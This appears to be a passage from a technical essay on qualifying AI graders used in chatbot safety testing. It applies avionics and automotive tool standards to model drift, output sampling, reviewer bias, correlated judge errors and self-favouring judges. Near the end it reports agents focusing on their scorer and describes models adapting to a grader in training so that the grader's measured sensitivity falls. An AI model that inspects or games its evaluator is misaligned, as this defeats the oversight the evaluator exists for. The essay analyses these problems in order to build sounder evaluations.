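Confidence from past use also assumes that the tool stayed the same. If the maker replaced the model after 39,000 of the 40,000 uses, only the last 1,000 count for the new version. Even if staff had noticed every miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.3%. A developer who doesn't know about the replacement will quote the lower bound based on all 40,000 uses.

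### One name, several models

Hosted models do change while keeping the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early study of this, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 had become much worse at deciding whether a number was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that all the test numbers were prime. The March version usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime", so the model's typical answer had changed more than its ability.

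A grader that starts to return "acceptable" more often will miss more failures, even if it understands the policy as well as before. OpenAI offered the two GPT-4 versions under separate dated names, and customers could avoid the switch only by choosing a dated name instead of the general one.

Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour either. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared outputs from commercial services hosting Meta's open Llama models with outputs from Meta's published weights, and several services differed detectably. A host can cause such differences by, for example, compressing the weights to save computing power.

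In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it had made the model too eager to agree with users. In September, Anthropic published an account of three faults in its serving systems that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the preceding weeks. One involved a hidden compiler bug that could make the software overlook the most probable next token. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting.

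The Anthropic case matters more for qualification, because a dated model name would not have protected a customer from faults in the serving software. The faults affected only some requests, so a developer could have run its reference set on an unaffected server and then graded real transcripts on a faulty one.

### When the maker retires the model

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both sold dated versions of their models and announced retirement dates in advance. That November Anthropic also committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise that customers could keep using them. Companies can change such terms, so the developer should keep a copy of the terms that applied when it qualified the grader.

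Retiring a grader doesn't invalidate safety claims the developer has already made, provided the developer kept the grader's outputs. But the grader can't support new claims, and its record of past use doesn't carry over to its successor. A grader with a promising record may also be retired before that record is long enough to justify confidence. The doctors' six releases, for example, would take a year at one release every two months.

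Retiring a model can also affect other tools. ZVEI's warning about removing a redundant tool applies to a developer that keeps one grader at TCL2 by using a second from another maker. If the second maker retires its model and the developer doesn't replace it, the first grader returns to TCL3.

IEC 61508 requires qualification of every new version of a tool used during development, but, as Conrad and colleagues note, the user may rely on evidence from an earlier version. For a grader, the developer can reuse the reference set, because its labels describe the transcripts and not the grader. The developer already has the 200 harmful conversations, which were the expensive part, and can measure the new version's sensitivity on them in an afternoon.

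The developer should compare the two graders on the same conversations while both models are available. Suppose the successor labels the same 20,000 conversations for which the old grader's 140 confirmed flags gave a corrected failure rate of 0.82%. The successor flags 200, of which staff confirm 165. It also catches 186 of the 200 harmful reference conversations, a sensitivity of 93%, so its corrected failure rate is 0.89%. The two estimates agree well, given their margins of error. Without this comparison, the developer might have first used the successor on a new chatbot and taken the rise from 140 to 165 confirmed failures to mean that the chatbot was worse.

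### Detecting a change

A developer can't prevent a hosted model from changing, but it can rerun a fixed set of reference transcripts on a schedule and investigate if the results shift. The usefulness of this check depends on how likely it is to detect a performance drop of a given size.

For example, before releasing the improved grader, the developer runs it 100 times on the 200 harmful reference conversations. It flags 170 on average, with a standard deviation of about three between runs. After release, the developer runs the grader on the same set every week and raises an alarm if it flags 160 or fewer, about three standard deviations below the average.

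If the maker changes the model and the grader's true sensitivity falls to 75%, the grader should flag about 150 of the 200. The exact number depends on chance in the run and on how many of the newly missed kinds of conversation happen to be in the set. Together, these two sources of variation give a standard deviation of about 5.3, so the chance of 160 flags or fewer is about 98%.

The table compares this with two other ways of running the check. Each has an alarm threshold that would give a false alarm in roughly one year out of ten. The figures are approximate and assume the change only adds misses.

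| Weekly check | Chance of detecting a drop to 82% | To 80% | To 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 new harmful transcripts each week, one run | 4% | 17% | 77% |
| The same 200 transcripts, one run | 19% | 55% | 98% |
| The same 200 transcripts, average of five runs | 75% | 96% | Over 99% |

Fixed transcripts work better than a new selection each week because the developer already knows how the grader handles each one, so variation in difficulty doesn't add noise. They also need no new human labels. Averaging five runs removes most of the remaining randomness and takes 1,000 gradings a week, or about half an hour at two seconds each.

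The developer should use the claim to decide how large a drop in sensitivity it needs to detect. With 140 confirmed failures in 20,000 conversations, a sensitivity of 80% instead of 85% would raise the corrected failure rate from 0.82% to about 0.88%. The original interval already reached almost 1%, so even a five-point drop matters here, and a single weekly run would miss it nearly half the time.

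The alarm for specificity doesn't need to be as sensitive, because staff read the flagged conversations and will notice the extra work if the grader starts flagging harmless ones.

The total may barely move when the grader changes on a narrow set of cases. If the new model misses all dangerous drug advice in Portuguese, but only four of the 200 transcripts contain any, the average would fall from 170 to about 167 and the alarm would probably not go off. The total could even stay at 170 if the model missed 20 conversations it used to catch and caught 20 it used to miss. So the developer should also compare results transcript by transcript. A conversation that the grader flagged on all 100 earlier runs but on none of this week's five deserves attention whatever the total is.

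A weekly check can also miss a fault that lasts two days or affects only some servers. During a release test, the developer can mix the reference transcripts randomly among the 20,000 real ones, so that both go through the same servers at the same time. The developer should send the reference transcripts only under terms that forbid the maker from training on them, or the next version may do well on them because it was trained on them.

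### What to repeat after a change

DO-330's rules for previously qualified tools distinguish a change in the tool's environment from a change in the tool. A grader has more parts that can change, and some of them belong to the developer. These rules would be a reasonable starting point:

| What changed | What the developer repeats |
|---|---|
| The maker's serving software, with the same weights | The fixed set with five runs, compared transcript by transcript |
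| The model version | The full validation. The count of past uses starts again from zero. |
| The grader's prompt or settings | The full validation, on transcripts that nobody used to tune the prompt |
| The harmful-content policy | Human labels for transcripts under the changed clauses, then the full validation |
| The type of conversation, such as a new language | New reference transcripts of that type, with separate results |
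| The chatbot under test | Sensitivity on failures from the new chatbot |
| The credit claimed | The classification, then whatever the new level requires |

The second row is strict even if the maker describes an update as minor and the fixed set shows no difference, because that set covers only failures the developer already knew about. The last row is the easiest to overlook because nothing technical has changed.

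The developer also needs a rule for what to do when the Monday rerun fails. A failure puts every label since the previous Monday in doubt, including those in a release test that finished on Friday. The developer has to keep that week's transcripts, find out whether the maker changed something, and grade the transcripts again with a version that passes. If the old version is no longer available, the developer has to validate the new one first, which delays the release.

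## Reviewing a sample of outputs instead of qualifying the evaluator

The developer needs all this upkeep only because nobody reads most of the conversations the grader labels. Both standards exempt a tool from qualification if people check its output, so a developer whose staff read all 10,000 conversations could use any grader without qualifying it. That would take the 830 hours the grader was meant to save. Reading a few hundred conversations is feasible, but it is only a partial check, and neither standard was written for partial checks.

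*Tool Validation* (Wildmoser, 2013), a tutorial for car makers, distinguishes between testing every output of a tool and testing the tool itself. Reading a sample of outputs falls somewhere between the two.

### What a sample is worth under each standard

In avionics, reviewing a sample of the grader's outputs doesn't remove the need to qualify it. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool that could fail to detect an error needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output, "including confirmation of the activity" that the tool takes over. The grader takes over the reading of transcripts, so confirming its work means reading the ones it passed, and the paper contains no exception for reading only some of them. The paper isn't official guidance, but EASA's condition that verification be "full" supports this reading.

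Reviewing a sample of outputs can't lower the qualification level of a grader that only labels transcripts, because that grader is already at TQL-5, the lowest level. It might lower the level of a grader whose scores are used to justify skipping other tests, since DO-330 lets an applicant argue for a lower level if other activities would probably catch the same errors.

ISO 26262 is more flexible because its TD rating reflects how confident the company is that something will catch the tool's errors. TÜV SÜD describes TD3 as "detection by coincidence", which fits a random sample fairly well. If staff read a random 300 of the 9,920 conversations that the grader passed, they have a 3% chance of reading any particular miss. If they read 1,000, the chance is 10%.

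The developer could reply that its claim concerns a rate, so the relevant malfunction is the grader missing too many harmful conversations, not giving one wrong label. On that view, a sample of 1,000 is very likely to reveal the malfunction. Sampling has some precedent in car electronics. *Whose Fault Is It?*, a paper on chip safety, describes how engineers pick random faults, analyse what each would do, and use the results to estimate the failure rates that ISO 26262 requires, with a margin of error.

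Both positions can be right, because a TD rating belongs to a particular error. If the developer listed the grader's potential errors as Wildmoser and colleagues do for ordinary tools, the list might include these two:

- **The grader misses more than 0.3% of what it passes.** A sample of 1,000 would show at least one miss about 95% of the time, which seems good enough for TD1. A sample of 300 would do so about 60% of the time, which is TD2 at best.
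- **The grader misses every conversation of one rare type.** If the test run contains four conversations with dangerous drug advice in Portuguese, a sample of 1,000 has a 35% chance of including even one. This is TD3.

Since the worst rating counts, the grader stays at TCL3 unless the developer claims only an overall rate. ISO 26262 doesn't define "high" or "medium" confidence numerically, and an assessor might disagree with the 95%. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls TD3 the "simple, safe choice".

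### Reading the flags and reading the passes

The developer can review two sets of transcripts, the 80 that the grader flagged and the 9,920 that it passed. When staff read the 80 flagged transcripts, they find 10 false alarms and confirm 70 failures. They can't find any missed failures in this set, because the grader flagged every transcript in it. If they stopped here, the developer would get a failure rate of 0.7%, and its claim of "below 1%" would look safer than before.

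The other 47 harmful conversations are among the passes, about one in every 211. If staff read a random 300 of these passes, they have a 24% chance of finding no harmful conversations, which could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the grader misses nothing.

The chance of finding nothing in 1,000 is only 0.7%, so a clean sample of that size is informative. By the rule of three from the previous section, no misses in 1,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the missed share, or about 30 of the 9,920. Adding the 70 confirmed flags gives at most about 100 harmful conversations in 10,000, which is about what the claim allows.

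That bound covers only these 10,000 conversations, but the developer's claim is about the model, and another 10,000 conversations would contain a slightly different number of failures. Allowing for this variation raises the upper limit to a little over 1%, and staff would need to read roughly 250 more clean transcripts to bring it back down.

With the example grader, staff would expect to find about five misses in a sample of 1,000. That would suggest about 50 misses among all the passes and a true rate of about 1.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.9%.

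### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long had the same problem with batches of parts. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed much of the standard solution, called acceptance sampling, between the world wars. An inspector tests n items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c are defective. Sampling can lead the inspector to accept a bad batch (the consumer's risk) or reject a good one (the producer's risk).

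The plan of reading 1,000 transcripts and allowing no misses has a consumer's risk of 5%, but its producer's risk is very high. For example, the improved grader has a sensitivity of 85%. It flagged 160 of 20,000 conversations, and staff confirmed 140. The claim of "below 1%" holds for that run if the 19,840 passes contain fewer than 60 failures, or about 0.3%. The grader probably missed about 25, or 0.125%, so it should be accepted. But the plan would reject it 71% of the time, because the sample would contain at least one of its misses.

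Allowing some misses helps, but it requires reading more outputs. Each plan in this table has about a 5% chance of accepting a grader when 0.3% of the outputs it passes should have failed. The figures are approximate.

| Misses allowed | Passed transcripts people read | Hours at five minutes each | Chance of accepting the improved grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 83 | 29% |
| 1 | 1,580 | 132 | 41% |
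| 3 | 2,580 | 215 | 60% |
| 5 | 3,500 | 292 | 72% |
| 9 | 5,240 | 437 | 87% |

The developer has to choose a row before anyone starts reading. Suppose it plans to allow no misses in the first 1,000, but whenever it finds one miss, it reads 580 more and allows one miss in total. Its chance of accepting a bad grader then rises from 5% to about 8%, and further extensions would raise it again. Inspectors who want the option to stop early or continue use plans that set out the stages beforehand.

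### Choosing which transcripts to read

Staff find few failures in a random sample. They can find more by reading the transcripts where failures are most likely, but the developer then has to correct for how it selected the transcripts.

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the passed conversations into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,920 passed conversations are about health, and these contain 35 of the 47 misses. Staff read 500 health conversations and find 18 misses, then read 500 of the other 8,920 and find one. They read half of the health conversations, so each miss found there represents two. They read about one in 18 of the others, so the single miss found there represents about 18. The estimate is 36 + 18 = 54 misses, which is close to the true 47.

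A developer who forgot to apply the weights would see 19 misses in 1,000 transcripts, conclude that 188 failures were hidden, and report a failure rate of 2.6% instead of 1.2%. Stratifying also reduces the margin of error to about ±30 hidden failures, compared with ±40 for a simple random sample of the same size, and guarantees that staff read many of the conversations where a mistake could do the most harm.

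Uncertainty-based sampling sends people the transcripts on which the grader seems least sure, for example because its label changes between runs. Ba and colleagues designed their score for panels of AI judges partly for this purpose. On average across their five benchmarks, the half of the items it ranked as riskier contained about 73% of the panels' errors. People who reviewed only that half would do much better than chance but would still leave more than a quarter of the errors in place.

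Graders often make the remaining errors confidently. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge in the panel chose the wrong answer. Ba and colleagues' score caught the error because the judges' probabilities shifted a lot when the conditions changed, but a developer who looked only for disagreement would have accepted the verdict. The York system that Clegg and colleagues describe has the same gap, because a risk that both models miss causes no disagreement.

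In the example with repeated runs, 38 of the grader's 47 misses were disguised conversations, which it passes on 95% of runs. If staff read the 400 passes with the least stable labels and find only the other nine misses, adding these to the 70 confirmed flags gives 79 failures, or 0.79%, and the false claim appears to hold. Weighting the sample can't correct this estimate, because the other 9,520 passes had no chance of selection.

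The remedy is to read a random sample of the rest as well. If staff read 600 of the 9,520 and find two misses, each represents about 16 misses in the full group, so the estimate rises to 9 + 32 = 41 hidden failures and a rate of 1.1%. The random sample shows that the claim was false, while the 400 doubtful transcripts are useful for giving the developer more failures to learn from.

### How reliable the readers are

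So far the calculations have assumed that a person who reads a harmful conversation will recognise it. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a conversation isn't the same as scanning an image, but only about 0.5% of the passes are harmful, so a similar effect seems likely.

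If the developer's readers miss 30% of the failures in the transcripts they read, finding none in 1,000 transcripts puts the upper bound on the missed share at 0.43%, not 0.3%. The limit on the total rises to 112 harmful conversations, and the claim fails. Staff would need to read about 1,430 transcripts to restore the 0.3% bound.

Airports project images of fake weapons onto the X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. The developer can similarly hide 50 harmful conversations from its reference set among those a reader reviews. If the reader finds 40 of them, the developer can divide the number of other harmful conversations the reader found by 0.8 to estimate how many there really were. The hidden conversations should include some subtle ones, since obvious ones, such as a recipe for explosives, are easy to catch.

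Readers' false alarms matter here, as they do in a reference set. If readers wrongly report a miss in 0.5% of outputs, a sample of 1,000 would produce about five false reports, as many as the example grader's real misses, so a second reader should check every reported miss.

### Deference to the AI's verdict

The developer might show readers the grader's label and explanation to save time, but this is risky because people tend to accept what an AI system suggests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected but still fell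 from 82% to 46%.

There is similar evidence for text. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. Annotators who saw a language model's suggestions weren't faster, but they often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models scored higher when they were evaluated against the resulting labels. A developer who checked its grader by having people review the grader's outputs would be partly measuring how persuasive the grader is.

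Readers should therefore label each transcript before they see the grader's label. If the grader passed every transcript in the sample, readers will know its labels even without seeing them. To avoid this, the developer can mix the 80 flagged conversations and the 50 hidden ones into the sample of 1,000 and tell readers only that it contains some of each.

Clegg and colleagues note that an anaesthetist who receives the York system's output might assume that a second model's check has left no critical omissions, and so look less carefully. Even a careful anaesthetist would find checking slow, because the quoted extracts from the patient's record were hard to match to the statements they were meant to support.

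Fatigue is another problem. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on radar watches, and they began to miss more jumps within the first half hour. Reading a thousand transcripts takes 83 hours. Splitting them among several people in short sessions would probably help, and the hidden conversations would show whether a reader's performance drops during the day.

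### When review costs more than validation

According to Wildmoser's tutorial, costs differ mainly because a company qualifies a tool once for each version but has to check the tool's output every time it uses the tool. Human labels on a sample of this release's transcripts can support a claim about this release only.

The table compares four approaches for a developer that tests six releases a year on 20,000 conversations each. It assumes that building a reference set takes 300 hours and that adding failures from each later model takes 40. Every approach except the first includes 13 hours for reading the flags.

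| Approach | Hours, first release | Hours, each later release | Hours, six releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every conversation | 1,667 | 1,667 | 10,000 |
| Read the flags and 3,500 passes | 305 | 305 | 1,830 |
| Read the flags and use a reference set | 313 | 53 | 578 |
| Read the flags and 1,000 passes, and use a reference set | 396 | 136 | 1,076 |

Reading 3,500 passes costs about as much as validation for the first release and several times as much for later releases, because staff who read random passes spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. Review is cheaper for small or one-off tests. With these assumptions, a developer that will use a grader only once, on fewer than about 3,600 conversations, should have people read them all and skip the reference set.

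The last row costs almost twice as much over a year as the reference set alone, but the extra reading tests the weakest assumption in validation, that the grader catches the new model's failures as often as it caught those in the reference set. If the improved grader's sensitivity on the new model is 85%, staff should find one or two misses in 1,000 passes, and they would find four or more only about 4% of the time. If its sensitivity has fallen to 60%, they would find four or more about 69% of the time. The developer can therefore treat four misses as a reason to stop and investigate. A sample of 1,000 transcripts is enough for this check, which is much easier than proving the claim from the sample alone.

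Car makers also combine the two approaches for conventional tools. Slotosch and colleagues write that a company can drop some of its checks when it uses a qualified tool, but that the qualification kits vendors sell sometimes add checks and restrictions, such as limits on the tool's input.

When the check fails, the combination also gives the developer examples of the new model's failures that the grader missed. Four missed conversations are too few to calculate a new sensitivity, but staff can see whether they have anything in common, search the other conversations the grader passed for similar ones, and add them to the transcripts used for tuning. As with a reference set, the revised grader then needs a fresh sample.

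## Evaluators that share faults with the model they judge

The developer could have a second model check every conversation that the grader passed, instead of having people read a sample. DO-330 discusses a similar arrangement in FAQ D.7, part of an appendix that explains the standard without adding requirements. In that FAQ, a company uses a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one, such as a checker that inspects source code from an unqualified code generator.

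Pothon lists four considerations from this FAQ. The checker must cover every objective that applies to the output, and the company must configure it correctly. No single error should affect both tools (common cause avoidance), and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker (protection).

To keep a single cause from producing faults in both tools, the company can have separate teams develop them, though the teams may work for the same company. The tools can also use different technical approaches. Pothon adds that tools sharing a library can't count as dissimilar, and that tools written in the same scripting language might not either, because a fault in the interpreter could affect both.

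A chatbot relates to its grader much as the code generator relates to its checker, although the chatbot isn't a tool. The table applies the conditions for avoiding common causes to three possible graders.

| Condition | The chatbot's own model | Another model from the same maker | A model from another maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | No | Partly | Yes |
| Separate training data | No | Partly | Partly, because makers use much of the same public text |
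| Different technical approach | No | No | No, because both are language models |

The same conditions apply between a grader and a second model that checks its labels. (DO-330's rule on programs that help to qualify a tool would cover a model that helps to validate the grader.)

To meet the coverage condition, the second model has to read the conversations that the first grader passed. Even then, agreement between the two doesn't show that either has applied the policy correctly. Pothon makes the same point about code generators, noting that two matching versions of the source code may both depart from the requirements.

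A grader from another developer can still make the same mistakes as the model it judges, even though FAQ D.7 accepts separate teams as a way to avoid common causes of error.

### Separate teams, same mistakes

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 cases two or more versions failed together, far more than independent failures would produce. Different programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

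Language models also seem to share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Having the same developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models agreeing more often on their wrong answers.

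The paper also shows that when the judge's own answer to a question was wrong, it marked the same wrong answer from another model as correct. So if a chatbot and its grader both wrongly treat two drugs as safe together, the grader will probably pass the dangerous advice. Shared errors should matter less for a recipe for explosives, which a grader can recognise as harmful without checking any facts.

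A panel of graders has the same weakness. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label shopping data, reports that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

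The strongest models may be the least independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different makers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40), but the correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07.

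The correlation of 0.56 may be too high, because a wrong reference label causes all the judges that answer correctly to be marked wrong together. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 5% of the pairs, the measured correlation would be about 0.33 instead of zero. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker models, but label errors affect the correlation more when judges are rarely wrong. This objection applies less to Kohli's labels, although people often disagree about the kind of question Kohli used.

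### What a second grader adds

The improved grader catches 85% of harmful conversations. If 20,000 conversations contain 165 harmful ones, it misses about 25. Suppose the developer adds a second grader and flags a conversation if either grader does. If the graders miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the harmful conversations, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The table uses the correlations from Hossain and colleagues. They come from a different task, so the results are only illustrative.

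| Second grader | Error correlation | Harmful conversations that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 25 |
| Catches 85%, independent errors | 0 | 4 |
| Catches 85%, leading model from another maker | 0.56 | 15 |
| Catches 66%, small open-weight model | 0.07 | 10 |

The small model is much worse at grading, but it works better as a second grader because it makes different mistakes. It would probably raise more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable conversations, staff would have to read almost 1,000 more. Reading 1,000 randomly chosen conversations that passed would take the same effort but find only about one missed failure, whereas the small model's flags would contain about 14.

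At a correlation of 0.56, the leading model from another maker catches 85% of harmful conversations overall but only 37% of those the first grader missed. That hardly justifies the medium confidence of a TD2 rating, so TD3 seems safer until the developer has measured how often both graders miss the same conversations. The developer can measure this by running both graders on its 200 harmful reference conversations. Both would miss about 19 of them at a correlation of 0.56, compared with four or five if the graders were independent.

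In avionics, using a second tool earns little credit. Pothon argues that two unqualified tools earn no more credit than one ("n x 0 = 0"), so a developer with two criterion 3 graders would still have to qualify one of them. He sees more benefit for criterion 2 tools at DAL A and B, where two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 might replace one at TQL-4. This could help a developer that cites a hosted grader's low scores to justify cancelling the doctors' review, since a hosted grader can't reach TQL-4.

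But this is Pothon's own view, and the industry user group that discussed the question couldn't agree. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) says only that using dissimilar tools changes whether qualification is needed and at what level, and is not an alternative to it. The developer would also have to show that the two graders are dissimilar. According to FAQ D.7, this may take more development records than qualification normally requires. Makers of hosted models are unlikely to supply those records.

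A different technical approach would be more convincing. For drug advice, an ordinary program could search each conversation for the names of medicines and look up every pair in a database of interactions. It would miss most other kinds of harm, but it wouldn't share a language model's errors about drugs.

### Graders that favour their own family

A grader may also rate text more highly because the grader's own model generated it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports this in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Models trained further to recognise their own summaries favoured them more strongly.

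Recent models still favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered the questions, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the gap only slightly. Without human labels, the comparison can't show which judge is right.

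Using a different model from the same family doesn't remove the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran 9,312 comparisons with four open-weight families, and no judge scored its own output. Each family still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

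Similarity between a judge and the model it scores can matter even when they come from different makers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them (average correlation 0.84), and the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

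Other studies found no clear favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared the failure rates that individual judges gave to different model families and found no strong tendency for judges to favour their own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for differences in quality and found no significant preference for a judge's own family in any of the three families it tested. The child-safety result is closer to the developer's task, since its judges also decided whether responses were acceptable. Favouritism may therefore be weaker when a grader labels answers against a policy than when it ranks them against each other. The developer can check this by comparing the grader's sensitivity to failures from its own family and from other families.

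This matters in two recent cases at Anthropic. The first is the behavioural audit of Claude Opus 5, in which the judge was another Claude model. The second is the company's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but cautioned that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

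If Claude gives too much credit to work by Claude, the 26% is too high. But a constant bias would not explain the rise. Even if the ratings doubled the true share in both months, the true share would still have grown from under 0.5% to 13%. The rise would be misleading if the bias had grown, for example because newer models write reports that the rater finds more convincing. It would help to have people and another company's model rate a sample of the same work.

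### A model that reacts to its grader

Tool qualification rules never had to require that the thing under test not act on the tester. A compiler generates the same code whether or not anyone will analyse it. Programmers sometimes rewrite code just to silence a checker, but the code doesn't do this on its own.

An AI agent that can run programs might try to read the grader's instructions or change its records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how their scorer worked. The protection condition in FAQ D.7 can apply here almost unchanged. The developer can run the grader on a separate machine, give the agent no access to it, and test that the separation holds.

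Separation doesn't help if the model has adapted to the grader during training. Suppose training against the improved grader removes 90% of the harmful answers that it catches and none that it misses. Of the original 165 harmful conversations in 20,000, about 39 would remain, of which the grader would catch 14 and miss 25. The grader's sensitivity would fall from 85% to about 36%, although the grader hasn't changed. A developer who still assumed 85% would estimate a failure rate of 0.08%, when the true rate is about 0.2%.

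The old reference set would not reveal this, because its conversations came from models that had not adapted to the grader. The developer should therefore keep the grader for release tests out of training. That works fully only if the two graders make different mistakes. A second grader that catches 85% of ordinary failures, but whose errors correlate at 0.56 with the training grader's, would catch about 22 of the 39 harmful conversations. The estimated failure rate would then be 0.13%, closer to the true rate but still too low.

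## Why qualification cannot show that testing was complete

A grader can only judge the conversations it receives. If no test conversation asks about a certain pair of drugs, even a perfect grader could pass a chatbot that gives users dangerous advice about that pair.

A developer that relies on test results claims both that each result is right, meaning that a test is valid or a reported failure is real, and that the tests missed nothing important. Qualification supports only the first claim.

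The avionics company could qualify the coding-rule checker against missed violations because the company could list every rule and every file in advance. "Missed nothing" meant that the checker gave the right answer for each rule on each file. A grader's misses are similar, because each one is a wrong label on an existing transcript. A test generator or red-teamer has no such list, because its misses are prompts it never wrote.

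An AI red-teamer whose clean run replaces the same testing by people would need only TQL-5. Its operational requirements might state that it makes 5,000 attempts across all 40 clauses of the policy and reports only failures that staff can reproduce. It could meet both requirements and still miss the model's worst failure.

### How avionics checks its tests

DO-178C sets criteria for when there are enough tests, rather than leaving that decision to whoever wrote them. Engineers derive the tests from the software's written requirements, then measure coverage in two ways. Requirements coverage shows whether every requirement has adequate tests, and structural coverage shows which parts of the code those tests ran. At DAL C, the tests must run every statement. At DAL B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At DAL A, they must also show that each condition within a decision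 can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a company uses an AI test generator for a function that limits how far an aircraft's flaps extend. The function has 12 requirements. The generator writes 90 tests, engineers confirm that each has the right expected value, and the function passes them all. When the engineers match tests to requirements, they find none for the twelfth, which covers what happens if two airspeed sensors disagree. They add some. A coverage analyser then reports that one branch still never runs. That branch discards negative airspeed readings, which no requirement mentions, so either someone forgot a requirement or the code shouldn't be there. The engineers can't simply write a test to run the branch, because structural coverage has to come from tests based on requirements.

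Finding either gap did not require examining the generator, because the requirements and the code are separate descriptions of the same function, and the coverage analyser is a separate tool that the company can qualify at TQL-5.

If neither the requirements nor the code addresses ice on a sensor, test coverage of both can reach 100% without any test of that condition. Avionics relies on separate safety analyses of the whole aircraft to find such hazards.

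### What a language model lacks

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains why these checks work badly for machine learning. Training data take the place of a specification, so there are no individual statements to match with tests. Testing ordinary software is also efficient because the structure of the program partly matches the structure of the problem, and most systems that learn from data lack this match.

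In the flap function, a specific piece of code handles disagreeing sensors, so an engineer can see whether a test reached it. A language model has no separate code for drug advice. A question about the weather goes through the same layers of arithmetic as a question about explosives, so a developer could run nearly all of the program with a handful of harmless prompts.

The developer's written policy covers only what the model must not do. A model could break a one-line rule such as "Do not give dangerous medical advice" with advice about any pair of interacting drugs, in any language, at any point in a long conversation.

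In conventional safety software, engineers usually design the measures against different risks not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. According to the technical report, however, training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles the others. A developer that retrains its chatbot to stop the drug advice therefore can't assume that last month's clean result on self-harm still holds.

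### A clean run and a weak search

Staff can replay a failure that a red-teamer reports, but a run that finds no failures could mean either that the model is safe or that the search was weak.

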